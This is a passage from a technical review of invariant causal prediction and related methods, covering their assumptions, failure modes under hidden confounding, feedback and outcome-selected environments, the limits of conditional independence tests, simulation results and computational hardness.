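When only X1 shifts, parent activation holds, but descendant activation fails because {X1, X2} passes. When only the noise in X2 shifts, parent activation fails because the empty set passes, and descendant activation holds because both sets containing X2 fail (the slope for {X2} alone drops from 2/3 to 2/5). With both shifts, only {X1} passes.

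In the first column, ICP gives the right answer even without descendant activation. If every set that omits a parent fails, then every surviving set contains all the parents. The set of parents also survives, so the intersection is exactly the parents, even if some of the other sets also contain effects of the target. To find every cause, ICP therefore needs shifts that expose a missing parent, but not shifts in the target's effects.

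Patel tested the loss of parent activation in simulations with 1,000 predictors and four true causes. The environments always disturbed the target's effects, but Patel varied how often they disturbed its parents. Each reported set was scored by the number of variables it shared with the true set, divided by the number in either set. With the intersection rule, the score averaged 0.41 when every new environment disturbed every parent, 0.15 when each parent was disturbed in only one, and 0.03 when no environment was designed to disturb the parents. False causes stayed rare throughout, at no more than 0.12 per run, and the reported sets shrank towards the empty set, as the theory predicts.

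When parent activation fails, there can also be more than one minimal invariant set. In the W example, {V} and {W} both qualify, so a researcher who picked a smallest passing set might choose {W}, which is not a direct cause. Even when the parents are the unique smallest invariant set, Patel considers the intersection easier to defend in practice. If one small set is wrongly accepted, it can determine the smallest-set rule's answer, but it usually only removes variables from the intersection.

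Patel also warns against testing predictors one at a time. The relation between the target and a single parent generally changes across environments, because the other parents shift too. In the example with X2 and X3, each cause fails the invariance test on its own, and only the pair passes.

### Searching for the largest invariant set

The last row of the table suggests looking for the largest invariant set, or more precisely the invariant set that predicts the target best, instead of intersecting all the sets that pass. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses this strategy. Its method fits one prediction function to all the environments by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, which grows with the gap between the function and the best prediction available in each environment from the same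 variables. In the table's last column, no single function of X1 and X2 is best in every environment, so using both incurs a penalty, while the function that uses only X1 incurs none.

Gu and colleagues characterise the set their method looks for as the target's parents, the children that the interventions leave undisturbed, and the other parents of those children. A child counts as disturbed if an intervention acts on it, or on another child of the target that affects it. They call the members of this set "pragmatic direct causes" because the available environments provide no evidence against them. In the example, when only X1 shifts, X2 is a pragmatic direct cause of Y even though it is an effect of Y.

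The method can recover exactly the target's parents if the environments include interventions on every child of the target that does not descend from another child. Barring degenerate cases, this condition is also necessary. The parents themselves do not have to change. In one example, the target has three children, X6, X7 and X8, and X7 also affects X8. Intervening on X6 and X7 is enough, because the effect on X7 carries over to X8.

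ICP has the opposite requirement because it excludes variables differently. It intersects all the sets that pass the invariance test, so it drops X2 once {X1} passes, even if X2 never shifts. It keeps X1 only if every set without X1 fails, which requires a shift that X1 helps to explain. A search for the best-predicting invariant set keeps X1 without any such shift, because X1 improves the prediction and never makes it unstable. It also keeps X2, which improves the prediction further, until X2's relation to Y changes in some environment.

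With more environments, the set ICP returns grows towards the set of Y's parents, while the largest invariant set shrinks towards it. With too few environments, ICP misses causes, and the method that returns the largest invariant set includes effects. An effect such as X2 may help predict Y, but changing it won't change Y.

### Predicting with undisturbed effects

The set that Gu and colleagues describe was already known as the stable blanket. Pfister, Williams and colleagues introduced the term in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019), where they wanted predictions that would carry over to new environments. They applied their method to liver proteins from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, with diet as the environment. For a protein involved in making cholesterol, the method separated other proteins with a stable relation to it from those whose relation to it depended on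 diet.

They also show why an ordinary regression on the pooled data can fail in a new environment. In one of their examples, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and the environments shift the mean of X2. The regression gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of those shifts. The weight falls as the shifts grow but never reaches zero, so a large enough new shift in X2 will make the prediction inaccurate.

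*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) applies the stable blanket to people who react to being predicted. An insurer might predict claims (Y) from a car's safety features and colour. Customers who learn how the prediction works may fit more safety features, which lowers their real risk, or choose another colour, which lowers only their premium. Predicting from the causes of Y alone protects the insurer against the second reaction, but it also ignores effects of Y that customers cannot manipulate.

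Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the target's parents under any fixed intervention that the customers could make. It excludes every child of the target that customers can act on, along with everything downstream of those children, and no predictor that avoids the excluded variables does better. Customers may instead choose their intervention in response to the predictor. If they do so to maximise the insurer's error, or to raise or lower the prediction at some cost to themselves, the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents. If they have other aims, the parents can do better.

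The stable blanket is not always the best choice among all predictors, because excluding every variable that might shift can increase the error more than the shift would. In one counterexample, Y is a fair coin flip and customers can manipulate its effect X2. A second effect, X1, equals Y when X2 is 0. When X2 is 1, X1 is a copy of Y with an error rate p below one half. The stable blanket is empty, because customers can manipulate X2 and X1 is downstream of it. Without X1 and X2, the best prediction is 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both has an error of at most p(1 − p) whatever the customers do, which is 0.09 for an error rate of 10%.

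This assumes that the insurer knows the causal graph. Otherwise it must look for sets that are invariant in the training data, and Kühne and colleagues point out that such sets may stop being invariant later, even with unlimited training data. Suppose the training environments in the example shift only X1. The best invariant predictor is then the average of X1 and X2, with a mean squared error of 1/2, against 1 for the causal predictor, X1 alone. If the noise in X2 later has variance v, the error of the average becomes (1 + v)/4, which equals the causal predictor's error when v is 3 and is twice as large when v is 7.

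## Theory: what happens when an assumption fails

The proof of ICP's guarantee starts from the claim that the target's parents are an invariant set. That claim can fail when an environment acts on the target, when an unmeasured variable affects both the target and its causes, or when the target feeds back into its causes. It can also fail when someone chooses the environments by looking at the outcome.

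If the parents fail the invariance test, ICP's output depends on the other sets. Peters and colleagues note that if those sets all fail too, the output is empty and so contains no false causes. If some other set passes, ICP can report false causes.

### An environment that acts on the target

If the environment directly affects the target, the causal graph has an arrow from the environment label to the target. No predictor lies on that arrow, so conditioning on predictors cannot block it. Under faithfulness, the target then depends on the environment whichever predictors are conditioned on, and every set of predictors fails the invariance test with enough data.

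ICP returns an empty report when no set passes, which is a useful warning that an assumption may have failed. It also returns one when the empty set passes, which is no evidence against the assumptions. The user can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether any set passed.

A failed assumption can also go undetected. In the earlier system, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2 and every noise variance is 1. Suppose environment 2 leaves X1 unchanged, raises the variance of Y's noise to 4, and changes the equation for X2 to X2 = 1.3Y plus noise of variance 1.3.

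| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 5 | No |
| {X1} | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 4 | No |
| {X2} | slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Yes |
| {X1, X2} | weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | weights 0.16 and 0.65, residual variance 0.65 | No |

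Only {X2} passes, so ICP reports an effect of Y as its cause, and more data makes the mistake more certain. No test on these data can rule out a system in which X2 causes Y and Y causes X1, with environment 2 changing X2 and X1 but not Y, because that system could have produced the same data.

The example violates faithfulness because two changes cancel. The extra variation in Y alone would raise the slope of Y on X2 to 5/6, but the new equation for X2 brings it back to 2/3. An exact cancellation is unlikely by accident, but people may produce something close to it on purpose. For instance, if X2 is a meter that measures Y, technicians may recalibrate it in each setting so that a given reading always implies the same value of Y.

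A small sample can cause the same error without any cancellation. Suppose environment 2 raises the variance of Y's noise to 4 and changes nothing else. All four sets fail in the population, but X2 and Y have the same joint distribution as in the original example, where {X2} often passed Method II with fifty observations per environment. At that sample size, {X1} almost always fails because its residual variance has quadrupled, and the empty set usually fails too. ICP will therefore identify X2 as a cause in most samples. Method II would need well over a thousand observations per environment to reject {X2} reliably. The alarm therefore depends on the power of the test, unlike ICP's ordinary guarantee.

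### Repairs for a target that changes

If only a few environments act on the target, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that there are at most V of them, without having to know which. A set then passes if it is invariant across some group of environments that leaves out no more than V. The parents are invariant across the unaffected environments, so they still pass with probability at least 1 − α, and the guarantee still holds.

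But other sets also pass more easily. In the example in the table, suppose we add a third environment that only raises the variance of X1 to 4, and set V to 1. Then {X1} passes on the first and third environments and {X2} on the first and second, so ICP reports the empty set. This is better than reporting a false cause, but it isn't informative. Adding a fourth environment, in which X1 has variance 9, solves the problem. {X2} is then not invariant across any three of the four, while {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass when the second environment is left out, so ICP reports X1.

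This repair is no use if every environment changes the target. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, look for a different kind of stability in linear models. In their example,

- Y = aX1 + X2 + noise
- X3 = Y + X1 + noise

where the coefficient a differs between environments and every other quantity stays the same. With all variances equal to 1, the best prediction of Y from the three predictors is

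½(a − 1)X1 + ½X2 + ½X3,

which is useless in a new environment where nobody knows a. But a also affects X3. The best prediction of X3 from X1 and X2 is (1 + a)X1 + X2, and anyone can estimate it in the new environment without seeing Y. Half of that prediction, minus X1, plus half of X3, equals the best prediction of Y for every value of a. Du and Xiang call such a relation an invariant matching property. They show that two training environments are enough to learn its coefficients, as long as the auxiliary prediction differs between them.

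The method needs the target to have at least one measured effect, since otherwise nothing in the predictors reflects the change. It also needs part of the system to stay the same across environments. In the example, the relation fails if the variance of Y's noise changes, although a similar relation for predicting Y from X1 and X2 alone still holds. That second relation fails if the environments change the coefficients in the equation for X3.

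Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, start from a causal diagram on which the user has marked the mechanisms that may vary. Their example is diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease risk. Cancer causes chest pain, aspirin relieves it, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin. Neither chest pain nor aspirin use belongs to any stable set, because the link between aspirin and smoking depends on the hospital.

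Subbaswamy and colleagues' method, graph surgery, deletes from the calculation the unstable mechanism, which here is the prescribing policy. It multiplies the overall probability of cancer by the probability of the patient's pain given cancer and aspirin. They also allow the target's own mechanism to vary, in which case no stable set exists.

Both methods are for predicting the target. The invariant matching property doesn't separate causes from effects. In Du and Xiang's example, a prediction of X2, a cause of Y, can replace the prediction of X3, an effect of Y. Graph surgery requires the user to know the causal diagram already. Of the three repairs, only the allowance for V affected environments still finds causes.

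### Hidden variables that do no harm

A hidden variable is harmless if it has no direct effect on the target, or if it acts only as independent, unchanging noise in the target's equation. Peters and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4, which also allows for environments with interventions on hidden variables that have no direct effect on the target.

The independence requirement excludes a hidden variable that lies between a measured cause and the target. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* that such a variable is also harmless, provided the environments don't change its mechanism. The measured cause then becomes a direct cause, as the knob does when the model of the grill leaves out the gas level. This no longer works if the neighbour borrows the gas bottle, because that changes how the knob affects the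 gas level.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder, H, is a different matter. Suppose that

- X = H + εX
- Y = X + H + εY

with all variances equal to 1, and that a second environment raises the variance of εX to 4. The true coefficient of X is 1. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5 in the first environment and 1.2 in the second, because X carries less information about H when its own noise is larger. {X} therefore fails the test. The empty set fails as well, since the variance of Y rises from 6 to 9. ICP reports nothing, and the user can see that every set failed.

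If the environments act further back, on a cause of Y's parent, ICP gives no warning that an assumption has failed. Suppose X1 affects X2, X2 affects Y, and a hidden variable H affects both X2 and Y. If the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4, the slope of Y on X2 falls from 4/3 to 7/6, so the true parent set {X2} fails the invariance test. But {X1} passes, because X1 is unrelated to H, and so does {X1, X2}. ICP therefore reports X1, the variable common to both passing sets, even though X1 affects Y only through X2.

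According to Proposition 5 of the original paper, this is as bad as it gets under faithfulness and with unlimited data. Even with hidden confounders, everything ICP reports is a direct or indirect cause of the target. The proof shows that any invariant set stays invariant if we remove the variables that are not causes of Y:

1. Take an invariant set that contains at least one such variable. Among these, choose a variable W that affects no other member of the set.
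2. Consider any path in the graph between the environment and Y that runs through W. If both of its arrows at W point into W, the path is open only when we condition on W or one of its effects, so removing W from the set cannot open it.
3. If an arrow leads out of W, following the path in that direction must eventually lead to a variable where two arrows meet. Otherwise W would be a cause of Y or of the environment, and it is neither.
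4. That variable is an effect of W, so neither it nor any of its own effects is in the set. It therefore blocks the path.
5. The set without W is still invariant, and we can repeat the argument until only causes of Y remain.

ICP intersects all the invariant sets, including this reduced one, so it cannot report anything else.

*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) warns that a Bayesian method built on the same invariance assumption can select non-causal variables when confounders are hidden. This doesn't contradict Proposition 5, which is about an intersection of sets and assumes that the tests make no mistakes. In a finite sample, ICP can also select an effect if the tests reject the set of parents and accept a non-invariant set, as in the fifty-observation example.

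A user who can't rule out hidden confounders should therefore read ICP's output as a list of causes, some of which may be indirect. Invariant ancestry search, the method of Mogensen and colleagues, is designed to produce such a list by taking the union of the minimal invariant sets. Their main results assume no hidden confounders, but the removal argument above still holds when there are some. A minimal invariant set cannot contain a removable variable, so it contains only causes of Y.

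Mogensen and colleagues also prove that their method and ICP agree exactly when the set of variables ICP reports is itself invariant. Users of ICP can therefore test the reported variables together for invariance, and if they fail, ICP has left out some causes.

### Finding causes despite a confounder

Peters and colleagues also describe a version of ICP for hidden confounders, modelled on instrumental variables, with the environment label as the instrument. An instrument is a variable that affects the predictors but has no direct effect on the target and no connection to the confounder. The usual test requires residuals that are independent of the predictors and have the same distribution in every environment. This version drops the independence requirement and checks only whether some choice of coefficients gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment.

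In the example with X and H, subtracting 1 times X from Y leaves H + εY in both environments, so {X} passes. The true coefficients always pass, so the bound of 1 − α on false causes still holds. The standard method for instruments, two-stage least squares, needs the instrument to shift the mean of the predictor and handles only one predictor per instrument. Peters and colleagues show that a shift in variance can be enough, with any number of predictors. They also argue that an instrument's direct effect on the target usually reduces this approach's power without leading to false conclusions.

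Under the weaker condition, regression no longer finds the right coefficients, so the user may have to search a grid of values, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of predictors. More sets also pass the test. In the original example, where only X1 shifts, the usual version of ICP finds X1. The new version finds nothing, because {X2} passes alongside {X1}. Y − X2 is the noise in X2 with its sign reversed, and that noise has the same distribution in both environments.

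Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid the search by assuming more about the interventions. They assume a linear system in which each environment adds a disturbance to the predictors that is uncorrelated with the existing noise. The average product of each predictor with the target's noise is then the same in every environment, but it doesn't have to be zero, as it does for ordinary regression. With one predictor and mean-zero variables, the estimate is the change in the covariance of X and Y divided by the change in the variance of X. In the example, the covariance rises from 3 to 6 and the variance from 2 to 5, so the estimate is 3/3 = 1, the true value.

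The causal Dantzig also works with feedback and with errors in measuring the predictors, if the errors have the same distribution in every environment. Its confidence intervals are valid only for large samples. With two environments, it gives a unique answer only if the difference between their matrices of average products of the predictors is invertible. When only X1 shifts in the original example, any coefficients for X1 and X2 that sum to 1 fit equally well. If the same environment also disturbs X2, the unique answer is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

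The causal Dantzig can give the wrong coefficient when its assumption about interventions fails. Suppose the second environment is a randomised experiment that sets X independently of H, with variance 5. A simple regression within that environment gives the correct coefficient of 1, whereas the causal Dantzig gives 2/3, because randomising X removes the link between X and H instead of adding a disturbance to X.

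Borriero and colleagues use separate instruments for the predictors whose effects may be confounded. They simulated a system with two targets, eight predictors and five hidden variables, two of them confounders. With 1,000 observations, their procedure found the correct parents in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for a version that ignored confounding. The user must know which effects may be confounded and supply an instrument for each. The procedure also selects one best-fitting set from those that pass, so ICP's guarantee does not apply to it.

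Borriero and colleagues then tried the method on measurements of eleven biochemical agents in cells, comparing a baseline condition with one in which a reagent acted on the protein PKC. With the proteins P38 and Erk as targets, the version that assumes no confounders chose Jnk, PKC and Akt as the parents. When Jnk was hidden, PKC and Akt alone no longer passed that version's test, but they did pass under the version with instruments, with a p-value of 0.55. So hiding a plausible confounder broke invariance in real data. The pass with instruments is weaker evidence, since a high p-value shows only that the test found no change, and that version's condition is easier to meet.

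García Meixide and Ríos Insua use averages to identify the coefficients. If the target's noise has mean zero in every environment, the mean of Y equals the true coefficients applied to the means of the predictors, even with confounding. A single predictor's coefficient can be identified if its mean is nonzero, while p predictors require environments that provide p linearly independent vectors of means. They combine this with prior distributions and test whether each variable is a parent. As the vectors of means get closer to linear dependence, the prior increasingly determines the result, so a result that stays near the prior gives the user some warning. The argument as stated requires the equation for Y to have no unknown constant, because one environment's averages could not separate the constant from the coefficient.

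### When the confounder itself shifts

In the examples above, H had the same distribution in every environment. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) studies the case where that distribution changes. For ICP, this is as bad as an environment that acts on the target, because the environment now affects the target through H, which can't be included in any set. Under faithfulness, no set is invariant. The instrumental version doesn't help, since it requires the environment to be unrelated to H.

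Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which the confounder's mean differs between environments. Y increases with X within each environment but decreases with X in a regression on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimization and two other methods designed for new environments gave similar results. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the mean and quantiles of X, recovered the correct direction because they contain information about the confounder. Adding a measured proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

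They suggest that shifting confounders could explain why, in an earlier benchmark of 16 real tabular datasets, models that used every available variable predicted better in new environments than models restricted to causal variables. They propose learning relationships specific to each environment, which suits prediction. For finding causes, their work mainly suggests measuring good proxies for the confounder, but an imperfect proxy will leave some of the shift unexplained.

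### Feedback through the target

Return to the cook who turns down the gas when the flame gets too high. Let X be the gas setting and Y the height of the flame, with

- Y = X + εY
- X = −½Y + εX

and read the equations as describing the state in which the two settle. A gust that raises the flame also leads the cook to lower the gas, so εY and X are negatively correlated. The invariance assumption requires them to be independent.

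With both noise variances at 1, the slope of Y on X is 0.4. If a second environment raises the variance of εX to 4, the slope becomes 0.82, although the effect of the gas on the flame is 1 in both. {X} and the empty set both fail the invariance test, which warns the user that an assumption has failed. As with a hidden confounder, the user gets no warning if the environments act earlier in the causal chain. If they change only the price of gas, which affects the cook's choice of setting, the set containing only the price passes, and ICP reports the price as a direct cause of the flame.

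The instrumental version of ICP and the causal Dantzig both permit feedback between the target and its predictors. In the cook's case, the covariance of X and Y and the variance of X both rise by 4/3 between the environments, so the causal Dantzig's estimate is 1. Du and Xiang also give an example in which their matching relation still holds when there is a feedback loop through the target. Peters and colleagues left open how far ICP itself could extend to general feedback.

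### Environments chosen by their outcomes

In an earlier example, splitting the data into environments by the sign of X2, an effect of Y, led ICP to report X2 as a cause of Y. The environment label depended on the noise in Y, so the parents of Y were no longer an invariant set.

Proposition 5's guarantee does not hold in this case, because step 3 of its proof assumes that none of the variables causes the environment, and here one does. A badly chosen label can therefore produce a false cause even with unlimited data, without any unlucky cancellation and without raising an alarm. This makes a bad label more dangerous than a hidden confounder, though easier to avoid.

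Selection by outcome causes fewer problems when the rule is the same in every environment. Suppose that every month the cook records only evenings when the flame exceeded the same height. Given the gas level and the igniter, the flame's distribution on recorded evenings differs from its distribution on all evenings, but the difference is the same each month, so the parents remain an invariant set. A linear test may still reject them, because cutting off the low values makes the relationship nonlinear, and the best-fitting line then depends on how the predictors are distributed.

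A researcher can also introduce the problem by choosing which environments to analyse. Suppose the system in which X1 causes Y generates twelve months of data, all in the same way, and the researcher picks the months with the highest and lowest average Y. Part of the gap between those averages comes from chance differences in the noise. A 5% test that compares the two months' mean residuals would wrongly reject {X1} roughly a third of the time. More data per month doesn't help, because the gap due to chance and the test's margin of error shrink at the same rate. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the months before looking at Y.

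## Simulations: tests, sample sizes and computing time

The proof of ICP's guarantee assumes a test that rejects the target's true parents with probability at most α. The causal assumptions don't ensure that a test meets this bound, so ICP with a bad test could return false causes even with perfect environments and no hidden confounders.

### No test is valid for every distribution

A set of predictors is invariant if, once their values are known, the environment label gives no further information about the target. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful all-purpose test for it exists. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time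 for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails. Such a test detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds at every sample size, even when the variables are bounded.

To see why, suppose a predictor X2 does not form an invariant set, and we alter its values from the tenth decimal place on, so that the tenth digit is even in environment 1 and odd in environment 2. The exact value of X2 now reveals the environment, so the environment label adds no information about the response once X2 is known, and conditional independence holds. But the data are almost unchanged, so a test that rejected {X2} before will still reject it, now wrongly. Checking the tenth digit wouldn't help, because the environment could be encoded in any digit.

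A test that was valid for every continuous distribution would make ICP almost useless. If there were two or more continuous predictors, the sets {X1} and {X2} would each pass with probability at least 95%, so both would pass at least 90% of the time. ICP would then report nothing, because the two sets have no predictor in common.

The theorem requires continuous predictors, so it doesn't apply when the only predictor is whether someone pressed the igniter. In that case, a user can compare the environments separately for "pressed" and "not pressed". The empty set is also easy to test because it involves no conditioning. Shuffling the environment labels many times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

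For everything else, a test has to assume something about the distribution. Method I, the exact test in the original paper, assumes a linear relationship and Gaussian noise. Shah and Peters propose a test with weaker assumptions, the generalised covariance measure. For ICP, the user predicts both the target and the environment label from the predictors in the set, using any regression method, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows. In its basic form, the test cannot detect an environment that changes only the spread of the target and not its mean, because the prediction errors stay uncorrelated.

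### The original simulation

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on random linear systems with Gaussian noise. They drew 100 settings and generated 1,000 data sets from each. The systems had between 5 and 40 variables, and each data set had 100 to 500 observations without interventions and 100 to 500 with them. The interventions rescaled the noise of either one variable or at least a third of the variables, and in some settings they also changed coefficients.

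With α at 5%, ICP selected a false cause in about 5% of data sets or fewer in every setting. Each of the other methods had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. They included several methods designed to find causes, as well as ordinary regression, which isn't.

ICP did less well at finding exactly the right set of causes. It was the best method in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54. Every block in the simulation had Gaussian noise, but pooling blocks with different variances produces a non-Gaussian mixture, and LiNGAM seems to have benefited from this. Peters and colleagues point out that no theory justifies using it this way. They also found no strong correlation between any single feature of the settings and which method did best.

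The low error rate is reassuring about the theorem but gives little evidence about the test's validity, because the data were linear and Gaussian, as Method I assumes. The simulation did break one of ICP's assumptions, since the interventions sometimes acted on the target itself. This caused no excess of false causes, which is consistent with the earlier result that when an environment acts on the target, usually every set fails and ICP reports no causes.

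### Environments that barely overlap

Patel measured how often different tests reject the true parents when the relationship may be curved. The simulated data had ten predictors, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. Interventions moved a variable's mean up or down by 2 and increased its noise. No environment changed the target's mechanism, so every rejection of the true parents was an error. A valid test would have made that error in at most 5% of the 150 runs.

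| Test | Wrong rejections, linear mechanism | Rising curve | Bounded curve | Rejects parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar predictions | 49% | 50% | 24% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, groups with similar predictors (chosen) | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 28% |

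The first two tests are natural choices, but both failed badly even in the linear case. Patel traces the failures to a lack of overlap between environments. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 1 in both environments, but its mean is 0 in one and 4 in the other. Only about 2% of each environment's values lie beyond the midpoint between the two means. If Y = X + 0.1X² plus noise, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 in the first environment and 1.8 in the second, although the mechanism is the same. A linear test with enough data will reject the true cause. A flexible test has to check whether a single curve fits both groups of points, with hardly any data between them.

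Stronger interventions help ICP find causes by making it easier to reject sets that aren't invariant, but they also reduce overlap, which can undermine the test ICP relies on.

This problem affects the two failed tests differently. The first compares prediction errors among observations with similar predicted values of Y. Two observations can have the same predicted value but very different predictors, so the environments remain unbalanced within each group. The second, the generalised covariance measure, has to estimate the probability of each environment from the predictors. With strong interventions, that probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a short range, and the regression makes the rise too gradual. Patel attributes this to the lack of overlap rather than to the regression's smoothing penalty. But a much smaller penalty cut the error rate from 100% to 13%, which suggests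 that the penalty also mattered a great deal.

The test Patel chose groups observations by the predictors themselves and shuffles the environment labels only within groups. With 150 runs, the standard error of a 5% rate is about 1.8 percentage points. The results of 6.7% and 6.0% are therefore compatible with a valid test, while 8.7% is about two standard errors above 5%. If 8.7% were the true rate, ICP's guarantee would hold with a probability of about 91% instead of 95%.

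The tradeoff is that the chosen test detects an added descendant only 28% of the time. This hardly matters for ICP, because the intersection drops the descendant as long as the set of parents also passes the test.

Wrongly rejecting the parents is more serious, though how serious depends on whether the test also rejects the other sets. The generalised covariance measure rejected nearly everything, so ICP would report no causes under the original convention and every predictor under Li and Goeman's. The first test in the table is more misleading, because it rejected the parents about half the time but accepted about a fifth of the sets with an added descendant. When a test rejects the parents but accepts the larger set, ICP can report the descendant as a cause.

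### How much data it takes

Patel also measured how recovery improves with sample size, again with 1,000 predictors and four true causes. After a screening step cut the list to ten candidates, Patel applied the chosen test to sets of up to four. The table gives the average overlap score over eight runs. A score of 0 means the method found no true causes, and 1 means it found exactly the right set.

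| Method | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | False causes per run at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP with the flexible test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Smallest passing set, flexible test | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ICP with a linear test | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Screening alone | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6 |

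With the flexible test, ICP found almost nothing until the sample size reached 2,000. ICP returns the intersection of the accepted sets, and a few wrongly accepted sets are enough to empty it. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted, on average, 25 of the 210 four-predictor sets and 0.8 of the ten single predictors. At 2,000, it accepted only 4 of the four-predictor sets and no single predictors.

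The linear test did better at every sample size, even though the true relationship was a straight line with a gentle wave added. The linear assumption was only slightly wrong, and it gave the test much more power. At a sample size of 2,000, linear ICP found exactly the four causes in half of the runs, compared with a quarter for the flexible version. A more strongly curved relationship could easily reverse this result.

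An overlap score can mislead. The Lasso, for example, found all four causes every time, along with six other variables. Screening alone also scored higher than ICP from 500 observations on, but at 2,000 it named one false cause per run. Someone who wants a list of promising candidates might still prefer screening, while ICP suits someone who would rather miss a cause than name a false one.

Getting every test right takes more data than getting most of them right. In a smaller study with eight predictors and three parents, the test rejected 92% of the incomplete sets of parents at a sample size of 500 and never rejected the full set. But it accepted the full set and rejected every incomplete set in only three of the eight simulated systems. That number rose to six at 1,000 observations and seven at 2,000.

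In the larger study, ICP with the flexible test named three false causes in eight runs at a sample size of 1,000, or 0.38 per run. Patel attributes these errors to runs in which the test rejected the true parents. Screening may have contributed, since it dropped about a fifth of the true causes at that sample size, and ICP can't test the full set of parents if one is missing. Eight runs are enough to show that such errors occur, but too few to estimate their rate well.

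### The number of subsets

Computing time is the other obstacle, because each additional predictor doubles the number of subsets to test. At a thousand tests per second, 20 predictors take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Testing only sets of up to four predictors reduces the 40-predictor search to about 102,000 sets, which take less than two minutes, but this shortcut relies on the target having at most four direct causes.

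Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that even a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard, so a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to be the answer. In this version, there are two environments, all relationships are linear, and the user knows the exact variances and covariances, so there is no sampling error. The task is only to decide whether some set of predictors has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments.

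NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The proof starts from 3SAT, the classic hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Gu and colleagues turn any such formula into a pair of environments that has an invariant set exactly when the formula can be made true. The problem stays hard even when the environments contain enough information to single out the right set.

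They contrast invariant prediction with ordinary variable selection, where finding the best small set of predictors is also hard in general, but the Lasso quickly gets close to the best predictions under mild conditions. For invariant prediction, they show that no fast algorithm can find even a reasonably accurate approximation in the worst case, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

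The theorem doesn't apply directly to ICP, because ICP also compares residual variances and reports only the predictors shared by all the sets that pass its test. A worst-case result also doesn't rule out methods that are fast on typical data. Gu and colleagues propose one, a regression on the pooled data that penalises each predictor according to how much including it could make the predictions vary between environments. It finds the causal coefficients with modest computation if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which the user doesn't need to know.

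### What screening costs

The usual way to reduce the number of sets to test is to screen the predictors first. For each target in their yeast study, Peters and colleagues cut thousands of genes to ten candidates and tested sets of at most three, which left 176 sets.

Screening adds a second way for the guarantee to fail. If it loses a true cause with probability δ, the chance of a report without false causes is at least 1 − δ − α. The usual bound of 1 − 2α, or 90% at the usual α of 0.05, assumes that δ is no larger than α. Patel's simulations suggest that δ can be larger. At a sample size of 2,000, screening kept 84% of the true causes on average. If it kept or lost each of the four independently, all four would survive only about half the time, and the lower bound would be no more than 45%.

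The actual error rate may be far lower than the formula's upper bound, and in those runs ICP reported no false causes. When screening drops a parent of Y, every remaining set often fails the test, so ICP reports no causes. But if X1 affects X2, X2 affects Y, and screening drops X2, then {X1} can pass the test, and ICP will report X1, an indirect cause, as a direct one.

Keeping more candidates is often worth the extra computing. When Patel raised the number of candidates from 6 to 14, the number of sets to test grew from 56 to 1,470, but the share of true causes that survived screening rose from 46% to 96%. The overlap score also rose, from 0.03 to 0.59.

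### Searching without listing every set

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* describes a way to search the subsets of predictors without testing each one. The method scores each subset by adding up the squared differences between environments in the regression coefficients and in the residual variance. In the population, the score is zero exactly when both are the same in every environment. A yes-or-no variable for each predictor records whether it is in the subset, and an optimisation program looks for the subset with the lowest score.

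The program saves time by ruling out many sets at once. It first lets the yes-or-no variables take values in between, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the score. Suppose the best set so far scores 0.2, and the limit for all sets that contain X7 but not X3 is 0.3. The program can then discard all those sets, a quarter of the total, without checking each one. If it stops early, it can still give a limit on how far its answer is from the best one.

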